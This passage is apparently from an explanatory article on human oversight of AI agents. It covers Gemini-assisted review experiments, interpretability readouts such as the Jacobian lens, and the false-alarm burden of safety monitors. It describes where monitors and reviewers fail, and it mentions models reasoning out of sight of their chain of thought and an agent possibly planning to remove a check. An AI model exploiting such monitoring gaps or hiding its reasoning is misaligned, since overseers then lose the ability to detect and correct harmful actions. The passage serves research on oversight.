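Shi and colleagues tested a version in which Google's Gemini divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to a person. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini got wrong working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one set of agent plans, people recognised 84.9% of the unsafe ones with Gemini's help, compared with 89.7% without it.

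The design may explain some of this. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of contributing their own. That brings back the confirmation bias found in other experiments on assisted checking. The experiment didn't test leaving more answers blank, which might help but would also give people more of the work.

### Reading a model's internal activity

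All these methods rely on what a model writes or does. Interpretability researchers try to learn what it is computing by examining the numbers inside the network, which could help when its reasoning doesn't appear in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

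One tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the activity in a model's middle layer into a list of words. If someone asks the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good readout might include "Texas", although the model writes only "Austin". To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes in a layer affect the model's later output, then average the results over many positions in many texts. Some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activity and gives little weight to the groups with poor readouts. It recovers intermediate steps more reliably but still needs a filter to remove misleading words.

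The evaluator then reads a few words or a short description instead of billions of numbers, but she still has to decide what the words mean. The word "permission" in a readout could mean that the agent plans to remove a check or that it is making sure one exists. It is also hard to test whether a readout is right, because researchers seldom know independently what a model was computing.

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey says the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text as the basis for monitors on its deployed models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025)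 explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can leave people with too much to check. Suppose one in 10,000 agent actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Investigating them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, so people would again be looking for rare faults among many harmless cases.
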